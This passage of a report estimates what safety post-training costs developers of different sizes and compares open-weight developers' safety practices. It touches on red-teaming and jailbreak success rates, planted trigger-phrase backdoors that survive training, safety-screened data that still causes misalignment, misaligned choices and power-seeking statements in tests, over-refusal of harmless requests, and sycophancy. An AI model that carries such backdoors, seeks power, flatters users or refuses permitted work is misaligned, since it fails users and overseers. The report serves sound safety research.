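Of the four reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking responses, but training with it barely improved the policy. Training with the lowest-scoring one raised the policy's score by six points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to building the reward model on a different model from the policy, and to using preference pairs whose prompts differ from those used in reinforcement learning.

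The two starting models, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, share a pretrained base and differ only in post-training, so sharing a base model doesn't guarantee a good fit. A bias towards familiar writing may contribute to a poor fit. When Malik and colleagues compared responses from eight models, reward models ranked responses from their own starting model somewhat higher than other reward models did.

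The experiment used only one policy and three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Reward models can also differ in the scale of their scores, so the same KL penalty can be weak for one and strong for another. The gap remained when the researchers lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, but they tested only those two values.

Skywork's results suggest the opposite. Training with its reward model built on Llama 3.1 raised a Qwen2.5 policy from 40.0 to 52.3 on four tests of conversation, slightly above the 51.2 of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Training with Skywork's smaller reward model, built on Qwen3, raised the policy only to 50.2. But Skywork drew the training prompts from its own pool of preference data, which removes one of the two mismatches, and the tests rewarded different qualities.

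An earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 lowered a Llama policy's score from 33.2 to 31.6 but improved the Qwen policy, so the model family alone is not enough to predict the result.

Benchmark scores aren't reliable even when the reward model and the policy start from the same model. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that they used as the policy. The one trained on multilingual pairs scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can judge content regardless of style, while the one trained on English pairs scored 79.9. But the English reward model raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Part of that advantage could be style, because the English reward model was more biased toward long answers and a language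 model judged Arena Hard.

A team that needs a reward model only for best-of-n sampling can reasonably choose one by its benchmark score. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the finished model. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the team's own checkpoint on the whole Tülu 3 mixture would cost only about $36.

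### Shared errors and leaked tests

Public reward models are less varied than they look. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on the first RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. New work keeps reusing the same pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drew most of its 130,000 training examples from UltraFeedback and Skywork's 80,000 pairs, which were also the starting set for Skywork-Reward-V2. A team that builds an ensemble from public reward models should check what data each one was trained on.

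Screening public data doesn't guarantee that it is safe to train on. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

A different problem with public tests is that developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Skywork's developers removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23 per cent of the flagged pairs were false alarms. A later search for runs as short as five words found no further real overlap, though a reworded test question could still get through.

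Malik and colleagues avoided much of this by taking about 70 per cent of their prompts from unreleased conversations with chatbots, but those prompts are now public too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared release dates instead, and left out the first RewardBench because it came out ten months before the base model. Under the same rule, a team starting from a 2026 model would have to leave out RewardBench 2.

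A reward model can also do well on a test by learning the test's quirks. Wang and colleagues point out that in the first RewardBench, correct mathematics answers appeared in a box and incorrect ones after the heading "Answer". GPT-4 had also selected some of the answers counted as correct, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

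### Licences

A dataset's licence may not cover everything in it. compar:IA carries an open licence, but people who use the dataset are not allowed to train on responses from proprietary models or from some open-weight ones. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) released a set of conversations with similar limits. Anyone may reuse the users' prompts with credit, but the models' outputs are for non-commercial use only (*PerSPL*, 2026). In two larger Arena sets, the outputs fall under each model provider's terms. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) dealt with this by publishing its labels and scores without the conversations.

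Reward models have the same problem. Skywork's best 8-billion-parameter model inherits Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, so a company has to check those terms as well as Skywork's.

HelpSteer3 shows how much work it takes to produce data that a company can use freely. Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's turns in the collected conversations with turns from other models, chose 17 models whose terms allowed commercial use, and signed a contract with Mistral to release responses from two models with stricter terms.

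A small team can avoid most of these limits by taking only the prompts from public data. It can generate the responses with its own policy, which makes the pairs on-policy, and label them with an openly licensed judge. Seven of the eight judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* have Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. The careful AI labels for 40,000 pairs cost $1,040.

### A procedure for a small team

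The cheapest sensible plan is to start with public reward models, test them on the team's own responses, and pay for more labels only if the models fail that test.

1. Choose three or four public reward models with suitable licences. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes on an H100, or 27 cents. Add one reward model trained from the team's own checkpoint on public pairs, for about $36.
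2. Generate 400 on-policy pairs, including harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Having two people label every pair costs $1,040 and gives an estimate of the label noise. With 400 pairs, each reward model's agreement rate has a margin of error of four to five points.
3. Run short reinforcement learning trials with the two best reward models. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 responses cost about $33 per trial. Then have people compare each trained policy with the starting model on 400 new prompts, which costs $1,040 for both.

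The whole procedure costs about $2,200, or less than 5 per cent of a small team's budget. A short trial can miss problems that appear later, so the full run still needs checks along the way.

If one trained policy clearly wins and handles the harmful requests well, the team has little reason to buy more preference data. If the reward model fails mainly on one subject, the team should buy pairs on that subject. If every candidate fails, the next step is to have AI label 40,000 on-policy pairs and people label the 6 per cent that the AI is most likely to get wrong. This costs about $4,200, less than a tenth of the price of having people label every pair.

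Training on the 400 human-labelled pairs afterwards can do more harm than good because the set is so small. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on human summarization data, and its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41 per cent to 20 per cent with 230 examples. It needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover. Two other models did not decline, but they could hardly summarize to begin with. The 400 pairs are more useful as a private test set, and a team that wants to train on human labels should plan to buy several thousand.

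## Adding up the bill for three sizes of developer

The four mechanisms and the preference pairs they rely on would cost a small team at least $70,000 with human labels throughout, more than its entire $50,000 budget. Public data and AI labels can reduce that to under $1,000. A mid-size developer would spend 12 to 31 per cent of its budget with human labels and less than 4 per cent with these substitutes. These figures exclude most staff time and any loss of ability in the finished model, either of which can outweigh the cost of compute.

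### What Olmo 3's accounts say about compute

The nine days of post-training in Olmo 3's $2.75 million price included several trial runs. Ettinger and colleagues tried four settings for supervised fine-tuning at the same time, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning took about five days, and stability problems took up at least one of them. After the release, the developers continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, at a cost of about $226,000 that is not included in the $2.75 million.

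Morrison and colleagues counted the GPU-hours for the whole project, including both model sizes and all the experiments. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is six times the headline price.

| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | All work, GPU-hours | All work ÷ final runs | Cost of all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 4,074,000 | 3.2 | $8.1 million |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,481,000 | 40 | $5.0 million |
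| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 300,000 | 14 | $0.6 million |
| Preference tuning | 1,900 | 67,000 | 35 | $0.1 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,413,000 | 12 | $2.8 million |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 8,335,000 | 5.6 | $16.7 million |

The project also used 4.9 million hours on a different chip, AMD's MI250X, to generate synthetic training data. If each of those hours counts the same as an H100 hour, synthetic data took 36.9 per cent of the total, reinforcement learning 10.7, supervised fine-tuning 2.3 and preference tuning 0.5. Reinforcement learning's share falls to 3.8 per cent if it includes only the GPUs that update the model, not those that generate its responses. All these shares are rough, because an MI250X does less work per hour than an H100.

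The accounts also show that the earlier estimate of $420 for one reinforcement learning run in the standard example is probably too low. Olmo 3 Instruct, with 7 billion parameters, is close in size to the standard example. Its final run trained on fewer tokens, 679 million compared with the example's billion, but took 3,777 GPU-hours and cost about $7,550. Generating responses took most of that time. In the reasoning models, the GPUs that update the policy sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for responses.

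Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also assume low GPU efficiency in reinforcement learning, at between 1 and 20 per cent of rated speed, while the standard example assumes about 40 per cent for training and scoring. A small team that runs on fewer GPUs may waste less time than Olmo 3's developers did, but it should budget at their rate. A short trial of a public reward model on 100,000 responses would then cost about $1,100 instead of $33.

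An ensemble looks cheaper. Scoring responses is a batch job that keeps GPUs busy, so four extra reward models should still cost about $110, or 1.5 per cent of a $7,550 run.

### The combined budget

The budget below extends the standard example to larger developers. The figures for the frontier lab are the least certain because no lab publishes them.

| Assumption | Small team | Mid-size developer | Frontier laboratory |
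|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $50,000 | $3 million | $500 million |
| Parameters in the policy and in each reward model | 8 billion | 30 billion | 200 billion in use for each token |
| Preference pairs | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Response tokens scored in reinforcement learning | 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 billion |

The low and high figures differ in how thorough the developer is:

- Preference pairs: People cost a small team $1.30 to $1.55 a pair. A mid-size developer pays between $1.30 a pair and $500,000 for a whole contract, and a laboratory pays $1.30 to $10 a pair. Substitutes range from free public data to careful AI labels at 2.6 cents.
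- Ensemble: Four extra reward models, either for the final run only or with ten GPU-hours of development for each hour of the final run.
- Pessimism: At the low end, five tuning runs of DPO with the added supervised loss. At the high end, five reinforcement learning runs at the prices Olmo 3's developers paid. The laboratory tunes by reinforcement learning in both cases, first on a 32-billion-parameter model and then at full size. Every developer also compares 2,500 pairs of responses.
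- Held-out set: A small team starts with 800 pairs and a mixture of AI and human checks during training. Its high figure covers 1,600 pairs, ten checks by people and enough responses to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The mid-size developer starts there and goes up to two sets of 7,200 pairs and a rate of 1 in 100,000. The laboratory goes on to 1 in a million.
- Red-team set: The small team collects 2,000 attacks and may refresh them four times. The mid-size developer adds 500 answers judged by experts, and perhaps a $95,000 bounty programme. The laboratory may repeat both in ten fields, four times a year. Substitutes are automated attacks, with experts kept at the high end for the two larger developers.

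All amounts in the next table are in thousands of dollars.

| Developer and labels | Preference pairs | Ensemble | Pessimism | Held-out set | Red-team set | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, human | 52–62 | 0.1–1.2 | 3.5–41 | 2.7–27 | 12–23 | 70–154 | 140–308% |
| Small, substitutes | 0–1 | 0.1–1.2 | 0.3–38 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.1–5 | 0.7–46 | 1–91% |
| Mid-size, human | 260–500 | 0.7–8 | 11–60 | 27–219 | 53–148 | 352–935 | 12–31% |
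| Mid-size, substitutes | 0–5 | 0.7–8 | 8–57 | 0.6–5 | 5–35 | 14–111 | 0.5–4% |
| Frontier, human | 1,300–10,000 | 236–2,600 | 960–32,000 | 219–2,000 | 148–5,000 | 2,900–52,000 | 0.6–10% |
| Frontier, substitutes | 0–26 | 236–2,600 | 960–32,000 | 5–50 | 35–7,600 | 1,200–42,000 | 0.2–8% |

For a small team that pays people to label its data, preference pairs make up three-quarters of the low estimate, and at $10 a pair they alone would cost eight times the team's budget. The sensible compromise is to have AI label the training pairs and people judge the tests. This costs about $19,000 at the low end, or 38 per cent of the budget, and the human judges can still expose the AI judge's biases.

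A developer can also have people label only the safety pairs and use AI labels for the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an open post-training mixture, modelled on Olmo 3's, in which 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs concern safety. If a tenth of the pairs in the standard example concerned safety, human labels for those 4,000 would cost $5,200.

Once a small team uses substitutes, labels add little to its bill, and most of the money goes to reinforcement learning runs. Five tuning runs at Olmo 3's price account for $38,000 of the $46,000 total. At the earlier estimate of $420 a run, the total would fall to about $10,000. The team could reach the low figure by tuning with DPO or best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning.

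The price of preference labels is also the factor that matters most to a mid-size developer that buys them. An increase from $1.30 to $10 a pair would add $1.7 million, more than everything else in its row. A frontier laboratory can absorb that increase. Its largest uncertainty is whether it tunes pessimism on the full-size model. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think cost $192,000. Scaling that up in proportion to parameters and tokens gives $6.4 million for one run, and five such runs account for most of the high figure.

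Substitutes are not always cheaper at the frontier. An automated red-teamer on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-Red might cost as much as one of these $6.4 million runs, which is more than the $5 million programme of human testers in the table. The automated system would make far more attempts, though.

Reasoning models cost more for developers of every size. One extra run at the price of Olmo 3 Think would add $192,000 to the mid-size developer's bill, so five extra runs would cost nearly a third of its $3 million.

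### Labels and compute once experiments count

The ratio of 3.1 between spending on labels and on compute, from Zhu and Kang, leaves out experiments. If final runs account for a share s of all compute, counting the experiments gives

labels ÷ all compute = 3.1 × s

Olmo 3's share of 17.8 per cent gives a ratio of about 0.55, but this is only one example from a non-profit developer. Estimating an industry-wide ratio would require evidence from companies.

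Denain and Wu estimated what it cost two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to train their released models. They compared each estimate with the research compute the company disclosed when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had earlier done the same for OpenAI's 2024 spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives an older figure for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, whose final training run used 37 per cent of the project's energy.

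| Developer | Research compute | Share for final runs | Labels ÷ all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | About $3 million, with experiments | 37% | 1.2 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3 | $16.7 million at $2 an hour | 17.8% | 0.55 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |

Labels would cost more than compute only if final training runs used more than 32 per cent of the compute. BLOOM's final run exceeded that share, but its training process was much simpler than those of current models. OpenAI is the most relevant case because Zhu and Kang's sample included GPT-4o.

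The company figures have wide margins of error. A video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and leaving it out lowers the company's share from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. Research compute also includes work on models that were never released. But the companies' shares would exceed 32 per cent only if all these uncertainties pushed them upward, so the claim that labels cost three times as much as compute doesn't hold once the cost of experiments is included.

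A small team that buys human labels still spends more on them than on compute. The labels cost $52,000 in the standard example, and three reinforcement learning runs cost about $23,000 at Olmo 3's price.

In one year, MiniMax spent 47 times the mid-size developer's assumed budget of $3 million on research compute. Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo 3, is not small either. Its *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA for open AI infrastructure. A developer with $3 million could not have paid for the $16.7 million of work behind Olmo 3. It can train a similar model only because Ai2 published the recipe, data and code, which lets others skip most of the experiments.

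### Staff time

Developers rarely publish staff costs. For a project of Olmo 3's size, the best public clue is its author list, which has more than 60 names, 30 of them marked as core contributors. If each of the 30 spent half a year on the project at $60 an hour, their time would cost $1.8 million, about two-thirds of the $2.75 million for compute. The half-year and the wage are assumptions, and many AI researchers earn much more.

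A small team might need 200 hours for the four mechanisms: 40 to write and test the ensemble code, 80 to tune pessimism, 40 to organize the held-out checks and 40 to decide which harms to test. At $60 an hour, that is $12,000, or 24 per cent of its budget. The human red-team figures in the table already include the 40 hours for deciding which harms to test. If the team uses substitutes at the low end, staff time is about 95 per cent of the real cost.

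Replacing a full ensemble with a cheaper design saves less than $110 of compute, and $110 pays for two hours of work. A team that spends a day on the change therefore loses money, unless it also needs the memory the change frees. Published code is worth more to such a team than a discount on GPUs.

Most of the work in those 200 hours would take about as long for a model ten times as large. A mid-size developer could assign three people for half a year, at $180,000, and still spend only 6 per cent of its budget. The work also gets faster with practice, as it did for InstructGPT, so a team training its first model probably pays the most.

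### What safety training costs in ability

The general ability a model loses through safety training, called the capability cost, isn't a direct expense, but making up for it can be expensive. In Leike's example of best-of-2 sampling on every query, a service that spends $10,000 a month on inference would spend another $10,000 a month. Within two months, the extra spending would exceed the $19,000 for AI-labelled pairs and human tests.

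*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews older results suggesting that small models lose the most capability. InstructGPT did worse than its starting model on some public language tests, and mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the drop. A 2022 Anthropic study found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Those models were far less capable than today's, and their training covered helpfulness as well as safety, so the 10-billion-parameter boundary may not apply now.

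In recent experiments, small models still lose some ability when trained for safety. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, using synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well for about 1 per cent of the training text. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But it averaged 45 per cent on seven ability tests, while the ordinary model averaged 49. Two versions given the documents only near the end of pretraining averaged 47.

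The fully trained version lost 11 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and none on following instructions. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind. They therefore could not measure how much scores vary by chance, and a two-point difference may be noise. The cheapest version, an existing model trained on another billion tokens, would cost about $58 in compute by the standard training formula, plus the price of generating the documents.

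Average scores on ordinary tests can also miss losses that appear only when a question sounds dangerous. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model answered harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, in English and five other languages. They measured the loss as the share of comparisons in which an AI judge found the altered version more helpful.

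Safety training reduced the helpfulness of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 clearly more in other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. Even in Chinese, where safety improved about as much as in English, most of the models lost more helpfulness. Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest questions. On the other questions, the safety-trained models answered nearly as often, but their answers tended to be less complete or less practical, which a developer who counts only refusals would miss.

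Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. Its capability loss was 57 per cent in English, 47 in Vietnamese, 45 in Thai and 44 in Arabic, but its safety training also protected speakers of the last three languages less. A low capability loss can mean that a safeguard isn't working, so a developer should always measure capability and safety together.

The altered models are an imperfect stand-in for models that never had safety training, so as a check, Yoon and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from the same base, one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples. The penalty was again higher in English, at 58 per cent against an average of 42 per cent in four other languages. This supports the result for Qwen3 but doesn't confirm the opposite pattern in the other families. Each model was tested on 300 questions per language, so gaps of a few points could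 be due to chance.

Both patterns make multilingual models more expensive. For every language it supports, a developer needs attacks, harmless prompts, and judges who speak the language. At the prices used for the small team's red-team set, each extra language would cost about $9,000 even if the instructions needed only translation. Five extra languages would cost $46,000, nearly the team's whole budget.

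### Whether the cost grows with model size

Canale has made the most direct attempt to measure how safety costs change as models grow. For each kind of failure, he fitted the formula

B = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters, B is the effort needed to bring the failure rate below a fixed target, and a and α are constants. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it. With an α above 1, the share grows.

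For the first measurement, Canale reused data from experiments on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to classify text. The researchers had repeatedly attacked the models with strings found by automatic search and trained them to resist. Canale calculated how much of this training compute each spam classifier needed before at most 10 per cent of attacks succeeded. The compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger needed about four times the compute. As a share of pretraining compute, the compute needed for this training fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

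However, the number of training rounds fell from 60 for the smallest models to five for the largest, which probably inflated the compute for small models and made α too low. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval too wide to be useful. The result also depends on the attack used in training, since none of the models reached the target when they trained against a weaker one.

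For the second measurement, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters himself, using small adapters and the same recipe for every size. The table gives the exponents for compute, with intervals adjusted for testing several risks at once.

| Failure | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Share of budget falls |
| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Share of budget falls |
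| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Hidden behaviour planted behind a trigger phrase | No single estimate | – | Undetermined |

Two extra runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the estimate for agreeing with the user to 0.83, which is still undetermined. At every size tested, 128 to 256 examples removed the planted behaviour when the training data included the trigger phrase, but without the phrase the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of five models. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger would use most of their resources finding it, and the formula doesn't count that work.

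For makers of small models, the number of training examples matters more than compute, because an example can need a human label. Compute per example is proportional to model size N, so if total compute scales as N^α, the number of examples scales as N^(α − 1). Over the full range of sizes, a model ten times smaller needed about 11 times as many examples to correct false answers and three times as many to correct risky aims. The smallest model met its safety targets in only one of six runs, because in the others it lost too much general knowledge during training.

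*aiXamine* (2026) also found that very small models do worse on safety. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, overall scores on its tests rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters. But its comparisons suggest that the training recipe, which a small developer can change, matters more than size.

The disadvantage of a smaller model seems to shrink above a few billion parameters. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky aims. With those exponents, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 1.6 to 1.7 times as many examples as a 30-billion-parameter one. In the standard example, the extra data would be an inconvenience with AI labels and a serious expense with human ones. The intervals around both exponents are wide, and the one for false answers includes 1, which would mean that both models need the same number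 of examples.

These exponents are not reliable enough to use in a budget. The Qwen experiments used questions with two possible answers, so training may have taught the models about the format as well as the failure. Large models had an advantage in correcting false answers partly because they started closer to the target. When the target was to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. A repeat on Qwen3 models supported both falling shares, but the result for risky aims depended on the smallest model. Local slopes also rose with model size, so the fits may understate the cost for frontier models, none of which Canale tested.

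The exponents also describe the cheapest part of the work. The 67 main runs took 68 GPU-hours in total, or $136. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation used 45 to 71 per cent of the GPU time. The formula omits both evaluation and the cost of discovering what to correct. A small team's red-team set costs $11,580 whether its model has 3 billion or 30 billion parameters. If discovery costs stay fixed while budgets grow with model size, makers of small models will spend a larger share of their budgets on safety, even where correcting each failure costs them no more than it costs makers of large models.

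## What smaller and open-weight developers do, and whether cost explains it

A small team has good financial reasons not to buy tens of thousands of human labels or pay experts to judge answers about weapons. Price explains much less of the safety work that larger open-weight developers leave out. Some rich companies publish no safety results or release models that are easy to misuse. Meanwhile, models from a Swiss public project and an American non-profit resist one standard set of attacks better than one of Meta's models does. Missing skills and weak incentives explain these cases better than price. Open-weight developers also get less protection for their money, because anyone can remove the safety training from a downloaded model at little cost.

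### What developers report

*Apertus 1.5* describes a Swiss family of open models in unusual detail. According to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), an outside test of these models, the 8-billion-parameter version generates 12 responses to each prompt, a single judge model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The developers used only three safety benchmarks to guide this work and saved the others to check the results. Human reviewers also checked every release candidate and could block it.

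Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a much larger open-weight model, with 501 billion parameters. In parts of its reinforcement learning, a judge model can veto a response that has passed the automated checks. A response therefore has to satisfy both graders, as it has to satisfy every ensemble member under the worst-case rule. Reflection staff made over 2,000 attack attempts in 96 hours, and the security companies Gray Swan and Irregular also tested the model. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

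*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) shows that a team can build a large attack set from public material. Its security team used a program to expand 808 prompts from five datasets into about 15,000 attacks. At the one cent per automated attempt assumed earlier, running them would cost about $150, though the longer conversations in the set would cost more. If variants of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the set provides about as much information as 1,500 independent attacks.

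GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is at the other extreme. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that Z.ai published no results for safeguards, agent security or cyber capabilities. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists Z.ai's methods for collecting and labelling its training and testing data as "Undisclosed".

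The table also includes two systems from large laboratories that earlier sections described. A dash means the evidence here isn't enough to answer the question, not that the answer is "no".

| Model or system | Check on scores during training | Held-out evidence | Attacks | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | One judge model | Most safety benchmarks; manual review | Public attack set; size of manual review unpublished | Independent testers before release |
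| LLMON models | – | – | About 15,000, from 808 prompts | – |
| Beam | Judge can veto an automated pass | – | Over 2,000 internal attempts | Gray Swan and Irregular |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | No results published | US government, after release |
| Anthropic's final classifier system | – | About 7,000 exchanges from people absent from the training data | 198,000 attempts | Paid outside testers |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red | – | – | Automated, with human attacks for comparison | – |

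No row shows an ensemble of reward models or a held-out set of human preference labels. An ensemble costs a small team about $110, so price probably isn't why these developers leave it out. They may do so because they increasingly rely on automated checks and judge models instead of trained reward models. They could still add a second judge from another model family, which would serve much the same purpose as an ensemble.

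The comparison has two biases. First, the Anthropic and OpenAI entries come from papers about safeguards, which contain more red-teaming than a general model report. Second, none of the open-weight developers with a known budget is small. The Swiss project and related work had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, worth about $18 million at $2 an hour. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours. Teams with $50,000 seldom write reports this detailed, so their practices are mostly unknown.

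GLM-5.2 also shows why a lack of published safety work is poor evidence that a developer did none. When CAISI tested the model with 31 public attacks designed to hijack AI agents, none succeeded, and it seemed to resist newly developed attacks better than the other open-weight models in the test. Z.ai may well have trained it to resist such attacks without publishing anything about it.

### Developer size and measured safety

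*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Huawei researchers, is the broadest comparison of open models. The researchers tested 32 models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public datasets. The prompts included 56 known jailbreak techniques, and the researchers then added attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. A safety classifier judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted.

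The ranking averages each model's worst result on each of the five datasets across the added attacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, DeepSeek's distilled R1 models and Mistral's v0.3 were the weakest.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect how much each institution invests in safety, but they did not measure investment or developer size. Developer size alone predicts the ranking poorly. The three leaders are all very large companies, but so is ByteDance, which finished near the bottom. Huawei's openPangu model did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. The study includes hardly any small developers, so it can't show whether they do worse.

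The number of parameters didn't consistently predict safety either, and training choices mattered more. After DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning examples from R1, the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 7.9 to 58.6 per cent. A small team that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose could weaken its safety in a similar way without noticing.

The study's ranking ignores false refusals and counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would have come first. The worst-case score also gives great weight to one type of attack. Seed-OSS answered only 0.6 per cent of harmful requests in one ordinary test, but 96.5 per cent under the strongest attack, which requires more control over the model than a normal chat window gives. Its low rank probably understates its safety for people who use it through an ordinary chat service.

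A smaller comparison in *Apertus 1.5* includes models from non-commercial developers. It uses HarmBench, with both direct requests and jailbreaks written by people.

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2, a non-profit | 21.0% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss public project | 26.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public project | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 39.2% |

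The richest developers are at both ends of the table. The models differ in age and size, and HarmBench is public, so a developer could have trained on it. Apertus's resistance also came with more false refusals. On a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent after alignment. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, but far too few to explain the increase.

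In government tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

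### Price and its rivals

Cost explains developers' choices best where people have to do the judging. Human preference labels alone would exceed a small team's budget. Even a project with plenty of compute can be short of money for labels, because it can't pay annotators with supercomputer time. That may be one reason the Swiss project relied on a judge model.

But cost can't explain why Z.ai published no safeguard results. The company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests has only 30 items, so paying two experts to spend half an hour on each answer would cost $1,800. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, though having people judge 400 responses for flattery would cost even less, about $260.

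Some gaps come from a lack of skill or experience rather than a lack of money. The Swiss developers trained their 8-billion-parameter model to follow a written charter, using 8,354 English safety prompts. They left this stage out of the 70-billion-parameter model because it lowered the model's scores, mainly in mathematics. They later traced the drop to an inconsistent setting in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With one 1,000-token response per prompt, the stage would take about four GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Even a hundred times that would cost under $1,000.

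The false refusals also look like a problem of method. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested safety training built from multilingual templates, which cost little to produce. Applied to the first Apertus base model, this training and a round of DPO cut harmful output on a multilingual red-team test to 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.7 for the developers' own finished model. False refusals fell from 82.6 to 23.7 per cent, but the score on school mathematics was also lower, at 46.9 compared with 63.3. The method needs careful tuning, since adding the templates to the fine-tuned Apertus 1.5 model raised false refusals from 3.6 to 44.9 per cent. Lack of skill can't fully explain weak safeguards either, since Meta and ByteDance have plenty of skilled staff.

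Lambert's account of contracts suggests that access to vendors is an obstacle for small buyers of preference labels. It seems to be less of an obstacle for outside testing, since Reflection obtained tests from two specialist firms for Beam, its first open-weight model.

Apertus's developers trained it on tens of thousands of examples in Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland, and smaller numbers in Swiss German. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* points out that the manual safety review covered English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, but neither Romansh nor Swiss German. Commercial annotators who speak Romansh must be scarce, but the developers had already found speakers through their own contacts and asked them to rate translations. They could have asked some of those speakers to judge safety too.

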